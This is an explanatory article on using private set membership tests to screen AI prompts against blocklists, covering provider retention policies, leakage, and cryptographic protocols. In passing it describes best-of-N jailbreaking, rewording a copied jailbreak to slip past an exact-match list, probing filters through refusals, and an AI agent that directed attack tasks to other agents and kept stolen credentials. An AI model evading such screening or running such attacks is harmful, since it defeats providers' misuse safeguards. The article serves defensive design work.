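# Private Set Membership Testing for Screening AI Prompts Against Blocklists

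## How AI providers screen prompts today

A private set membership test is a cryptographic protocol for checking whether one party's item is on another party's list when neither wants to show the other what it has. It could be used to screen AI prompts. A prompt is everything a user sends to an AI model in one request, including any images or files. Providers, the companies that run the models, check prompts for signs of misuse such as child abuse imagery, fraud or preparation for a cyberattack. They currently run these checks on prompts in readable form and often keep copies for some weeks afterwards.

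Many business customers dislike letting AI providers hold their prompts. A bank or a law firm may have good reasons to keep its documents away from an outside company, even if nobody there intends to read them. A private set membership test could in principle help. The provider would check each prompt against a blocklist, a list of items already judged harmful, and would learn nothing about prompts that do not match. How much this would change depends on how providers handle prompts now.

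### From the keyboard to the log

Suppose a lawyer at a bank pastes a draft contract into an AI assistant and asks for a summary. Before the text leaves the laptop, software encrypts it, scrambling it with a secret key so that only a machine with the right key can restore it. The software uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also protects online banking and most web browsing. The internet company that carries the data can see which service the laptop contacted and roughly how much data it sent, but it can't see the contract.

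TLS protects the text only in transit. The server that receives the text decrypts it, and the provider does not always own that server. OpenAI uses Cloudflare's worldwide server network to decrypt requests to its US and European regional addresses inside the chosen region, so Cloudflare's machines handle the readable request before OpenAI's do. Customers can also rent a model through a cloud company. If the bank uses Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon processes the data instead of Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

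After decryption, the prompt sits as plain text in the memory of the provider's computers. The way providers run their models today requires this, because the model computes its answer from the words of the prompt and can't use an encrypted contract. The safety checks run on the same plain text, and the answer then goes back to the lawyer's laptop under the same encryption.

So far the provider's machines have handled the whole contract, but nobody at the company has seen it. Whether anyone does depends mostly on what the provider stores. It stores some data only to run the product, such as saved conversations and the cache in which OpenAI may hold a model's intermediate calculations, in encrypted form, for up to 24 hours to avoid repeating them. It stores other data for safety, such as OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain the prompt, the response and the output of the automated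 checks. If an employee ever reads the lawyer's contract, it will most likely be in a safety record like these logs.

### Known items and new ones

Providers check prompts by matching them against lists and by running classifiers on them. OpenAI does both, according to *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), an overview of the company's safety measures as of October of that year. Its guardrails include hash-matching and blocklists, and it runs classifiers on text, images and audio in real time. To find child sexual abuse material, it uses Safer, a classifier from the American nonprofit Thorn, and blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks down such imagery.

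Matching against a list starts with an analyst, who looks at an image, confirms that it is illegal, and adds its hash to the list. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a piece of data, and the same file always gives the same hash. When a user uploads an image, the provider computes its hash and looks for it on the list. Companies can share such a list without sharing the images.

With a cryptographic hash, any change to the data gives an unrelated fingerprint. SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash, turns "hello" into a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. This makes cryptographic hashes ideal for confirming that two files are identical, but they can't match a picture to a cropped copy, so image matching often relies on other kinds of hash that tolerate small changes.

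A hash list of any kind contains only items that someone has already found, so it won't include a newly made image or a request for ransomware in new wording. To catch these, the provider needs a classifier, a model trained on examples to score how likely a new item is to belong to some category. Safer, for instance, can score a photograph that no analyst has catalogued, and misuse classifiers for text do the same for prompts and answers. Many text classifiers first convert the text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings are close together. "How do I pick a lock?" and "Ways to open a door without the key" have almost no words in common, but their embeddings should be close.

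The score is an estimate, and the provider has to choose the threshold at which it will act. If the threshold is low, the classifier produces false positives by flagging harmless prompts, such as a nurse's question about a fatal dose of a painkiller. Raising it lets more real misuse through. This problem is much smaller for a list lookup, at least one that requires an exact match, because an item is either on the list or not. The lookup is also much easier to carry out privately, because it only has to compare fingerprints, whereas a classifier has to compute on the whole text.

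### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

Other companies' software sends prompts to OpenAI through its API. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for the API for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. Customers can apply for one of two exemptions, Modified Abuse Monitoring or zero data retention (ZDR), both of which exclude their prompts and answers from the logs. ZDR also overrides any request from the customer's software to have OpenAI store a response.

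The exemptions have limits. OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps any image the classifier flags for manual review, even under ZDR. It does so because the law requires providers to report apparent material of this kind, according to a footnote in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw the exemptions from a particular customer for a particular model, with written notice. It may then keep the customer's content in encrypted logs that no human reviews unless the law requires it. If OpenAI thinks it necessary for investigating or preventing a severe risk, it may instead keep the content its classifiers flag and let staff read it.

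ZDR is also a product for businesses, and people on ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans cannot get it, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. The most recent addition to OpenAI's rules is Private Safety Processing, an automated review of stored traffic that hides the content from OpenAI's staff. The company previewed it in August 2026 and now lists it as a form of ZDR.

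For most of its models, Anthropic does not keep the content of API conversations by default, according to its current developer documentation. An older help article, *How long do you store my organization's data?*, gives a weaker default of deletion within 30 days. Under a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, Anthropic agrees not to store prompts or answers after returning the response. Even then, it keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and if its automated systems flag a session, it may keep the prompts and answers for up to two years. Under its standard commercial terms, it can keep the classifier scores for flagged chats for seven years.

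In June 2026 Anthropic announced a stricter retention rule for its most capable models. The original notice, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, took effect on June 9 and required prompts and answers to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offered the models. The rule first covered Claude Fable 5, which is generally available, and Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use. Customers with a ZDR agreement had to turn on retention in any workspace where they wanted to use either model. Anthropic has since extended the rule to the successors of both models, most recently to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and publishes the list of models in *Covered Models*.

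By default, no Anthropic employee can read the conversations stored under this rule, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled procedure, for example after an automated system has flagged it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

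Anthropic relaxed the rule within three months. On September 1 it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which customers keep the monitored data in their own cloud storage and, on Anthropic's side, only automated systems read it. It offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1 in the meantime. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the new system reached public beta in November. CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change, because thirty days remains the default for every model on the list. The interim exemption covers eligible customers' own internal business applications, and Anthropic may modify or withdraw it.

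Consumers have less bargaining power. Anthropic already retained consumer-plan conversations before the June rule, so the rule changed nothing for those users. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes deleted chats from its back-end storage within 30 days. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced a five-year retention period for users who allow the company to train on their conversations.

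Zero data retention (ZDR) limits the copies of a prompt that exist after the provider has answered. The provider's machines can still decrypt the prompt and run classifiers on it, and Anthropic applies its real-time classifiers to all traffic, including ZDR traffic. Under all of these arrangements, the provider can learn something about an innocent prompt.

### Why customers object and why providers want to look

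The fullest account of the customers' complaints is in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), which draws on conversations with more than 100 companies, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Many of these companies must follow rules about who may see certain information, such as privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. They accepted that a person should review flagged conversations, but wanted the reviewer to be one of their own staff, with the right training and clearance. A company that lets a new vendor store sensitive data also has to tell its own customers, amend its contracts with them, and satisfy its internal rules on storage and audit.

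Anthropic's post is promotional, and some of the praise for the product comes from companies that helped design it. The providers' responses are stronger evidence that the objections were serious. Anthropic reworked a policy it had only just introduced, and OpenAI built its own system after concluding that compulsory retention conflicts with many organisations' security obligations and their commitments to the people they serve.

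Providers justify looking at prompts by pointing to attacks that can't be detected from any single prompt. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example, quoted by Axios, of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Anthropic cites best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Another case is when someone steals a customer's login credentials, since the thief's requests may look ordinary one by one and stand out only against the customer's usual traffic. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026, which Pogorelec summarises, documented an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials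 from one session to the next.

Anthropic seems to have believed this argument enough to accept a business risk. In a risk report that Axios quoted, the company predicted that the 30-day rule would be "unpopular with customers" and would "pose real risks to our business success". Neither company stated in its announcement how many attacks it caught only by looking across stored requests, rather than by checking each request alone. Without that number, it is hard to tell how much the retention improves safety, though the examples show that the need is plausible.

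They also limit what a membership test could do, because it checks one item at a time. No sensible blocklist would include either question in Houze's example, since honest security engineers ask them every day, and a thief with a stolen password may never send a listed prompt. A membership test might therefore replace the lookup in a list of known material, but finding patterns across many requests would still need another method.

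OpenAI's 2025 safety overview and API data rules describe no cryptographic membership test for screening text prompts, and Anthropic's retention documentation describes none either. Either company may run checks it has not published, and other providers may work differently, so this is far from proof that no provider uses such a test. The list matching that OpenAI does describe appears to be the ordinary kind, in which the provider receives the upload in readable form and compares it with the list. A provider that works this way sees the full content of every prompt, whether or not it matches. A private test would aim to tell the provider when a prompt is on the list and reveal nothing about prompts that are not.

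## Who holds the prompt, who holds the list and who learns the result

A private membership test is easiest to define with an imaginary notary whom everyone trusts. The user gives the notary an item, x, which could be a prompt or its hash. The list holder gives the notary the whole blocklist, a set S. The notary checks whether x is in S, sends one agreed party a single bit (1 if it is, 0 if it is not), and then forgets everything.

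In practice, the two parties exchange messages directly, without a notary. Cryptographers call the exchange secure if neither party can learn or do anything through it that it could not with the notary, which is exactly what "learns nothing else" means.

Even with a perfect notary, a dishonest user can submit harmless text for checking and then send the model something different, because the notary accepts any x. The answer may also reveal what the user has. If S contains only one leaked memo, whoever receives a "yes" learns that the user has that memo.

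Researchers often define the user's privacy through a game. In *Gyokuro* (2026), which describes a membership test that uses protected hardware, an attacker who controls the server picks two items and puts both on the list, so the answer will be "yes" for either. The user's software chooses one of them at random and runs the test on it. The test is private if no attacker can identify the chosen item more often than by guessing.

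*Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues at Google, 2023) sets a similar requirement, called request privacy, for checking files and links on a phone. It adds blocklist privacy, meaning that the reply reveals nothing about other items on the list, and verdict privacy, meaning that the list holder does not learn the result.

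### What real protocols leak

Working protocols usually reveal a little more than the notary would. Many show each party how many items the other put in, although *(If) Size Matters* (Ateniese, De Cristofaro and Tsudik, 2010) gives a way to hide the size of one party's set. The length of a blocklist is rarely sensitive, but the number of queries can be, because software that cuts a prompt into passages and tests each one reveals the prompt's approximate length to the list holder. The timing of the queries also shows when the user is at work.

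Shortcuts that reduce the server's work leak more about the user. In some designs the user's device sends the first few bits of the hash, so the server searches only part of the list. In others the device checks a rough local filter first and contacts the server only about possible matches. Thomas and colleagues reject both for encrypted messaging, because the bits narrow down what the user has and, with a local filter, sending a query at all suggests that the user has something that looks like a listed item.

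How much a party can learn also depends on whether it follows the protocol. A curious party follows it but studies every message it receives. A cheating party may send malformed messages, lie about its input or secretly work with another party. Some parties cheat only when they expect not to be caught, and Thomas and colleagues think this may be the most accurate model of the organisations that compile blocklists.

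SecureDNA is a free service that screens orders for synthetic DNA against a secret list of dangerous sequences. In *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) worked out what each participant could learn. If an order contains no hazards, a curious database operator learns its total length and possibly whether parts of it also appear in other customers' orders. A cheating DNA manufacturer can probe the list by submitting sequences that nobody ordered.

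### Why the provider already has the prompt

The notary's job ends with the check, but the user of an AI service also wants an answer to the prompt. That creates a problem for private screening:

1. To answer a prompt, some computer has to compute on its content.
2. If that computer is one of the provider's ordinary servers, the prompt is there in a form the provider can read.
3. A provider that can read a prompt can compare it with any list it has, with no need for cryptography.

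A private membership test between the user and such a provider therefore hides the prompt for a fraction of a second at best, until the user's software sends the same text to the model. If the software ran the test first and held back the prompts that matched, the test could even have the opposite of its intended effect, because the provider would never see those prompts but would receive every harmless one in full.

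The first and third steps are hard to dispute. The second has exceptions, because the computer might belong to the user, the hardware might keep the provider from reading the prompt, or the prompt might stay encrypted throughout. A test could also be worth running to protect the prompt from someone other than the provider.

One objection is that a company able to read prompts does not necessarily read them. When OpenAI's automated review, Private Safety Processing, flags something, OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the content. If a bank mainly fears that a stranger will read its client's contract, this may give it most of the protection it needs.

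However, the protection depends on the provider's rules and on the provider following them. The provider can change the rules, an intruder on the server can ignore them, and outsiders can't easily check whether they are followed. When OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, it had not yet published the technical details, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that nobody else could verify that the system traced patterns without anyone at OpenAI reading the content. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and protected hardware can give stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone.

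Even if the objection is right, it doesn't make a membership test useful here. Access controls keep staff away from the content. An ordinary lookup on the server that reported only matches would give staff the same information as a cryptographic one, with less computation.

### Five arrangements

Whether a membership test is worth running therefore depends on where the model runs and who has the list.

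| Arrangement | Who can read the prompt | Who is protected from whom | What a private membership test adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosting, provider has the list | The provider, and often a cloud company | The user from eavesdroppers on the network | Nothing |
| Ordinary hosting, an outside body has a secret list | The provider, and often a cloud company | The user from the list holder, and the list holder from the provider | A way to check prompts without exchanging prompts or list |
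| Model runs in protected hardware | The software inside the hardware | The user from the machine's operator, and from the provider if its software is trustworthy | Little, unless the list must stay out of the hardware |
| Model runs on encrypted data | Only the user | The user from the provider | A check that the provider could not otherwise make |
| Model runs on the user's device | Only the user | The user from everyone else | A check that the user can switch off |

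**Ordinary hosting** is the cheapest arrangement, and most providers use it. In *Confidential Prompting*, Li, Gim and Zhong (2024) note that it exposes the prompts and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to the cloud company and anyone who breaks into its machines. Adding a membership test would not change this exposure.

A private test has a clear purpose when **an outside organization holds the list**. Suppose a government laboratory keeps a list of passages from unpublished work on dangerous viruses. It can't give the list to every AI company, and the companies can't send it their customers' prompts. A private test would check the prompts against the list without showing the laboratory the prompts or the companies the list. The AI companies would still see their users' prompts.

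SecureDNA has worked this way since late 2022. A DNA manufacturer has to read an order to fill it, just as an AI provider has to read a prompt to answer it. The manufacturer's software cuts the order into short, overlapping pieces, as small as 30 letters of genetic code, and turns each piece into a hash with the help of separate servers that hold a secret key. It sends the hashes to the database, which returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied". Anyone with the whole key could hash every possible piece to uncover both the orders and the list. The designers therefore split the key among several servers, and in their example at least three of five must cooperate to use it. When Baum and colleagues screened more than 67 million letters of DNA from real orders, 96% of the sequences had no match.

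Such a list may not need to be secret. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano et al., 2025) describes a way to attack the secrecy of SecureDNA's list. The SecureDNA team replied that secrecy was not very important, partly because public documents already describe most known hazards. Secrecy matters more for the few hazards that scientists have only just discovered. Sherman and colleagues still consider it an important goal, but point out that a much simpler design would be enough if the list were not secret. Screening AI prompts would also be simpler without secrecy. If a list holder is willing to share its hashes, as the Internet Watch Foundation does with its list of abuse images, the provider can do the lookup itself and no prompt has to leave the company.

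**Protected hardware** means a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor whose memory even the machine's operator should not be able to read. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source system that runs language models in TEEs on commercially available Intel processors and Nvidia H100 chips.

How much this protects users depends on the software inside the TEE. According to Li and colleagues, users of most commercial services all share one copy of the model in one TEE. This keeps prompts from the cloud company, but users still have to trust the provider, whose software handles everyone's prompts. A separate copy for each user would be safer but would need much more memory. A model with 13 billion parameters needs about 26 gigabytes for its weights, so a chip with 80 gigabytes has room for only three copies. Li and colleagues propose keeping each user's prompt in a separate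 process and sharing only the model.

Inside a TEE, the software that answers the prompt can also check it against a list with an ordinary lookup and release only the result, so a cryptographic test is usually unnecessary. A cryptographic test would help if the list holder did not trust the hardware with the list, or if the user wanted a second layer of protection in case the hardware leaked. *Gyokuro* accounts for such leaks by letting the attacker in its privacy game see everything that the TEE handles outside the cryptographic steps.

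Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, would give the strongest protection. A provider could return an encrypted answer without ever having the readable prompt. It could not screen that prompt by ordinary means, but it could use a private membership test instead. The lookup could run under the same encryption, though the result would be encrypted with the user's key, and the provider would need the user's help to read it.

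Li and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the overhead of running a language model under encryption ruled out real-world use, particularly because the model's non-linear steps are hard to compute that way. Some systems replace those steps with approximations, but then the provider can't use its existing trained model without changes.

Running the model on **the user's own device** keeps the prompt from everyone else, provided that the model is small enough and its developer is willing to give out the weights. A private test would let the device check the prompt against a list without revealing the prompt, and it takes little computation. In the faster of two designs by Thomas and colleagues, the phone stores a scrambled copy of the list, which takes about 98 megabytes for a million entries. Each check sends 32 bytes in each direction and takes a 2022-model phone less than a fifth of a millisecond,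 not counting the network delay.

However, nobody can force the user to run the check, and Thomas and colleagues explicitly exclude tampered software from their threat model. That is reasonable for phishing links, because the person who runs the check wants the warning. Someone who asks a model on their own laptop to write ransomware does not want it and can delete the check. The check might still help an honest user whose AI assistant is about to open a file that others have already identified as malicious.

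### Who gets the answer

The designer of a useful membership test still has to decide who receives the result from the notary. Thomas and colleagues compared eight earlier designs for checking content on users' devices. Two of them, including Apple's 2021 proposal, reveal the result to the list holder, and most of the others reveal it only to the user's device.

A user who learns the result can probe the list by submitting guesses. WhatsApp's contact search, for example, sends a phone number to WhatsApp's servers and tells the user whether it has an account. WhatsApp sees the number, so the search is not private, but the user gets the same yes-or-no answer that a private test would give. Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, used the search to confirm 3.5 billion accounts. Paganini (2025), in *Researchers devised a new enumeration technique that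 exposed 3.5B WhatsApp profiles*, reports that they checked more than 100 million numbers an hour without WhatsApp blocking them, and that Meta has since fixed the flaw. Better cryptography would not have stopped them, because even a perfectly private test would have answered every query.

Phone numbers are few enough to guess easily, but nobody can try every possible prompt. Even SecureDNA's shortest pieces, 30 letters from an alphabet of four, allow 4³⁰ or about 10¹⁸ combinations, which would take more than a million years to try at the speed of the WhatsApp study. However, an attacker seldom has to guess blindly. Someone who has copied a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards, from an online forum needs only one query to learn whether that text is on the list. If it is, they can change a few words and try again.

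Some protocols also leak the list faster than one guess at a time. *Detecting Stuffing of a User's Credentials at Her Own Accounts* (Wang and Reiter, 2019) studies this problem for websites that ask one another whether a password has turned up in suspicious logins. It measures a protocol's "extraction complexity", the average number of queries after which a cheating user can test any item offline as accurately as the protocol would, so that the list holder can no longer limit the guessing.

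The number of queries a cheating user needs to copy the list varies greatly with the design. An earlier protocol by Wang and Reiter stores the list as a compact table of bits, and each query can reveal one bit to a cheating user. If the list has 100 passwords and the table wrongly reports a match one time in a million, a few thousand queries are enough to copy the table. Their 2019 protocol raises the number to at least half a million at the same error rate. This proven minimum depends on the error rate and does not grow with the length of the list, so the designer of a blocklist with a million entries would want a much lower error rate.

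If the provider learns the result instead and can read the list, a match shows that the prompt is one of the listed items. If the list has only one item, the provider knows exactly what the user wrote. For a known abuse image, this exposure is the purpose of the check. It is more worrying if the item was listed by mistake, or if a government has used its influence to turn the check into surveillance. Thomas and colleagues give both as reasons to keep the result from the list holder.

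Even if only the provider learns the result, users can infer it from any reaction they notice, such as a refusal or a suspended account, and so probe the list. Thomas and colleagues compare this to a spammer emailing their own address to see whether the filter stops the message.

A protocol can also withhold the result from both sides. *Multi-Party Private Set Operations from Predicative Zero-Sharing* (2025) uses a membership test that gives each side one random bit. The two bits differ exactly when the item is on the list, but neither side can learn whether it is from its own bit alone. The two sides could then use their bits in a further joint computation that releases the model's answer only if the bits are equal.

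In that case the system could refuse to answer, but the provider would not know that a match had occurred, so it could not warn the user, close the account or report a crime. The user would see the refusal and might work out the reason. Models refuse for other reasons too, but if a prompt is refused and the same prompt with an extra comma is answered, an exact-match list is a likely explanation.

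### Limiting the number of guesses

The usual defence against probing is to limit how many queries each user can make. SecureDNA's key-holding servers allow only as many hashes as DNA manufacturers could plausibly need. This works only if the servers verify who is sending the queries, and Sherman and colleagues found that SecureDNA's did not. An attacker who tricked an honest manufacturer into connecting to a corrupted server could then pose as that manufacturer and get around the limit. Sherman and colleagues built a working version of the attack, and SecureDNA adopted their fix in version 1.1.0.

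SecureDNA's team told Sherman and colleagues that it also monitors the system for unusual behaviour and steps in when it sees any. It periodically changes which variants of known hazards are on the list, so that some of what an attacker has learned goes out of date. But the original hazards stay on the list, so an attacker can still look for those.

Lookup limits are also weaker when one person can control many accounts. In September 2019 WhatsApp allowed 60,000 lookups a day, according to the conference slides of Gegenhuber (2026), *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*. At that rate, a single account would need more than two years to make 50 million lookups. An earlier study made about that many by combining several simulated phones.

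AI providers have an advantage here because many of their users log in and pay, which makes extra accounts more expensive. But if the system checks every prompt, a limit on checks is also a limit on prompts. A business customer may send millions of prompts a day, and a limit high enough for that customer also allows a lot of guessing. Wang and Reiter suggest that the system could require a CAPTCHA when an account attracts unusually many queries, but that would not suit a company whose software sends prompts automatically. No reasonable limit would stop the person with the copied jailbreak, who may need only two or three queries.

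## How private membership protocols work

Query limits only help if the protocol reveals nothing beyond its answers. In the most obvious design, the user sends a hash of the prompt instead of the text, and the list holder checks whether that hash is on the list. This reveals too much, because the list holder can also hash guesses and compare them with what the user sent. If the user sends a hash that begins 2cf24dba, for example, the list holder can discover that the prompt is "hello" by hashing that word.

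Long texts are harder to guess, but length alone doesn't make them safe. In November 2026 Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, posted a hash of the 16-word title of an unreleased Anthropic paper so that he could later prove he had known it. The quantum computing theorist Aaronson (2026) reports in *Now It Can Be Told* that Michael DeBono recovered the title with the help of two AI models, Gemini and Fable, essentially by guessing every plausible title. Many prompts are easier to guess than that title, because people copy them from websites or paste in documents that others also have.

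Hashing the text with a secret key would stop the guessing, because only someone with the key could compute the hash. But a user who had the key could test unlimited guesses against the list, and if only the list holder had it, the user would have to hand over the prompt for hashing. The protocols below solve this problem in different ways. Two methods that use fewer resources avoid it and are good enough for some lists.

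### Sending part of the hash, or downloading the whole list

Have I Been Pwned is a service that tells people whether their passwords have leaked. The user's software hashes the password and sends only the first five characters of the hash. The service returns every listed hash that begins with those five, and the software looks for the full hash among them. Each character has 16 possible values, so there are about a million prefixes. If the list has a billion passwords, each reply contains roughly 950 hashes, and the prefix doesn't reveal to the service which of them, if any, matches the user's password.

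The prefix still reveals 20 bits of the hash, which may be enough to identify a prompt. If the list holder has good reason to think that a prompt came from a collection of 1,000 documents, it can hash all of them, and usually only one will have the same prefix. Identifying the prompt is even easier if the software checks several passages separately, because each passage has its own prefix and few documents will match them all.

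Google's Safe Browsing, which warns people about dangerous websites, reduces the number of queries sent to Google. Educated Guesswork's blog post *Can we make Safe Browsing safer?* describes the version that Firefox used when the post appeared. The browser downloads the first 32 bits of each hash on a list of about three million, and checks the hash of each address against these prefixes. It contacts Google only if it finds a match, which happens by chance for about one harmless string in 1,400. Google then returns the full hashes that start with that prefix, and the browser checks the address against them.

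This works well if the list holder is honest. A dishonest list holder could add the hash prefix for facebook.com, so that browsers contacted the list holder whenever someone visited Facebook. If it returned a full hash that didn't match, the user would see no warning. The same trick would work with the hash prefix of a leaked memo.

Google's *Real Time Mode* describes a newer version of Safe Browsing that contacts Google more often. The browser stores a list of sites that are probably harmless and checks any other site live. This catches phishing sites that exist for only a few minutes, too briefly to be included in a downloaded blocklist. Chrome sends these checks through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address from Google. A relay would be less useful for prompts, since a prompt containing a bank's contract can identify the bank.

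The other method that needs little computation is to give the user the entire list. With 128-bit hashes, a million entries take up 16 megabytes. The user's software does every lookup locally and sends nothing, so the list holder learns nothing. Educated Guesswork notes that this protects users better than a relay does, because they don't have to trust two companies not to collude. The hashes have to be long, or an attacker could create a malicious item with the same hash as a harmless one and get the harmless item blocked when the list holder adds the malicious one.

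However, anyone with the hashes can test guesses as fast as their own computer allows, with no query limit. The protocols below are therefore worth their overhead mainly when the list has to stay secret, or when it is too large or changes too fast for every user to keep a copy.

### Blinding the hash

An oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF) lets the user obtain a keyed hash of an item without showing the item to the list holder or learning the list holder's key. It works because raising a number to the power r and then to the power k gives the same result as using k first. The user can therefore disguise the item's hash with a random exponent r, let the list holder apply its secret key k as an exponent, and then remove r.

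This example uses small numbers, with all arithmetic done modulo 23, which means dividing by 23 and keeping only the remainder. Each hash is one of 11 numbers (1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 13, 16 and 18). Multiplying any two of these gives another number in the set, and raising one of them to either of two exponents that differ by 11 gives the same result.

1. The list holder chooses the secret key k = 5. Its list has two items, whose hashes are 3 and 2. It raises both to the fifth power and publishes the results, 3⁵ = 13 and 2⁵ = 9.
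2. The user's item, x, has the hash H(x) = 3. The user picks a random r = 4 and sends H(x)ʳ, which is 3⁴ = 81, or 12 modulo 23.
3. The list holder raises 12 to the fifth power and sends back 18.
4. The user removes r by raising 18 to the power 3, because 4 × 3 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. The result is 13, the same as H(x)ᵏ.
5. The user finds 13 on the published list, so the item matches.

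If the user's item had the hash 4 instead, the protocol would give 4⁵ = 12. The published list contains only 13 and 9, so there would be no match.

The list holder saw only the number 12 in step 2. A hash of 2 with r = 10 would also have produced 12, as would a hash of 4 with r = 5. For every possible hash except 1, which real systems exclude, exactly one choice of r produces 12. The list holder therefore can't work out the hash from this message, even with unlimited computing power.

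The key is less well protected. The user knows that 12 became 18, and can find k by trying each exponent in turn. This is easy with 11 numbers but impractical in the groups that real systems use. Davidson, Faz-Hernandez and colleagues, in *Oblivious Pseudorandom Functions (OPRFs) Using Prime-Order Groups*, specify the protocol for several elliptic curves, where adding points replaces multiplying numbers. Each group has at least about 2²⁵² elements. The key's security depends on how hard it is to find k from a group element and the result of applying k to it, which is called the discrete logarithm problem. In a group of 2²⁵² elements, the best known methods for ordinary computers need about 2¹²⁶ steps, far more than any existing machine can perform.

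The best known attacks reduce the strength of the key by half of log₂ Q bits for an attacker who makes Q queries. A billion queries reduce it by 15 bits, but an attack would still take about 2¹¹¹ steps, which is infeasible. Guessing listed items one at a time remains the bigger threat.

A dishonest list holder could also use the wrong key for a particular user, making listed items appear clean. Davidson and colleagues include a verifiable version to prevent this. In the small example, the list holder would announce in advance that its key turns 8 into 16. It would then send a zero-knowledge proof with every reply. Here, the proof would show that the same exponent turned 8 into 16 and 12 into 18, without revealing that the exponent is 5. The proof guarantees that the list holder used the announced key, but not that the items on the list belong there.

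Google's Password Checkup, which warns people when someone has stolen their login details, uses this kind of blinding. Its list contains billions of stolen logins, too many to send to every browser, so the browser also reveals a few bits of the hashed username and downloads only the matching part of the list. Apple's 2021 design for finding known abuse images among users' photos also used blinded hashes.

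The method would suit a case like the government laboratory's secret list of passages about viruses, with the AI provider acting as the user. The provider would download the keyed hashes once and blind the hash of each prompt. It couldn't test a guess about what is on the list without making a query that the laboratory could count.

### Computing on an encrypted item

Another kind of test uses homomorphic encryption, which lets the list holder do the comparison without being able to read the item or the result. The list holder first turns its list into a polynomial. For a list containing 2, 5 and 7, the polynomial is (x − 2)(x − 5)(x − 7). Computed modulo a prime, it is zero if x is one of those numbers and nonzero otherwise.

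With 17 as the prime, the product expands to x³ + 3x² + 8x + 15. To check the number 4, the user encrypts its first three powers, which are 4, 16 and 13 modulo 17, and sends them to the list holder. The list holder multiplies the encrypted powers by its coefficients and adds them up:

13 + (3 × 16) + (8 × 4) + 15 = 108, which is 6 modulo 17.

The list holder does the whole calculation on encrypted values, so it never sees the 6. It then multiplies the encrypted result by a random nonzero number, say 10, which gives 60, or 9 modulo 17. The user decrypts the 9 and concludes that 4 is not on the list. For an item that is on the list, such as 5, the polynomial comes to 6 + 24 + 40 + 15 = 85, or 0 modulo 17, which stays zero when multiplied by a random number.

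The random multiplier protects the list by making every result other than zero equally likely, so the user learns only that the item did not match. Without the multiplier, a user who learned that the polynomial equals 6 when x is 4 could rule out many possible lists, and a few more queries would reveal all three entries.

A real list might have a million entries, so its polynomial would include the millionth power of x, which is impractical to compute under encryption. Each encrypted number contains a small random error, or noise, which grows with every multiplication until the result can no longer be decrypted correctly. In *Fast Private Set Intersection from Homomorphic Encryption* (2017), Chen, Laine and Rindal combined several techniques to avoid this problem.

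One of these is batching, which packs thousands of numbers into separate slots of a single encrypted message so that one operation applies to all of them at once. Another is to sort the items into bins. Both sides use the same public hash function to assign items to bins, so an item only has to be compared with the entries in its own bin. If the list holder spreads a million entries over 8,192 bins, each bin has about 122 entries, and its polynomial is short enough to compute. Each slot holds the item for one bin. A user with a single item fills the other slots with dummy values, so the list holder can't tell which bin contains the real item.

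The user can also send a few well-chosen powers of x so that the list holder needs fewer multiplications. If the user sends x, x², x⁴ and so on up to x⁶⁴, the list holder can compute x¹⁰⁰ by multiplying x⁶⁴, x³² and x⁴.

With these techniques, Chen, Laine and Rindal compared 5,000 items with a list of 16 million in 36 seconds, after 71 seconds of preparation. The two sides exchanged 12.5 megabytes, or about 2.5 kilobytes per item. These low averages depend on filling the slots, because a single item takes nearly as much work as thousands. A large AI provider could easily fill them, since a service that receives a billion prompts a day gets 5,000 in less than half a second.

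The items in that test were only 32 bits long, which is too short for screening prompts. If prompts were hashed to 32 bits, about one in 4,300 harmless prompts would match an entry on a million-entry list by chance. At a billion harmless prompts a day, this would cause more than 230,000 false positives daily. Hashes of 80 bits would make chance matches negligible, but checking them takes more computation.

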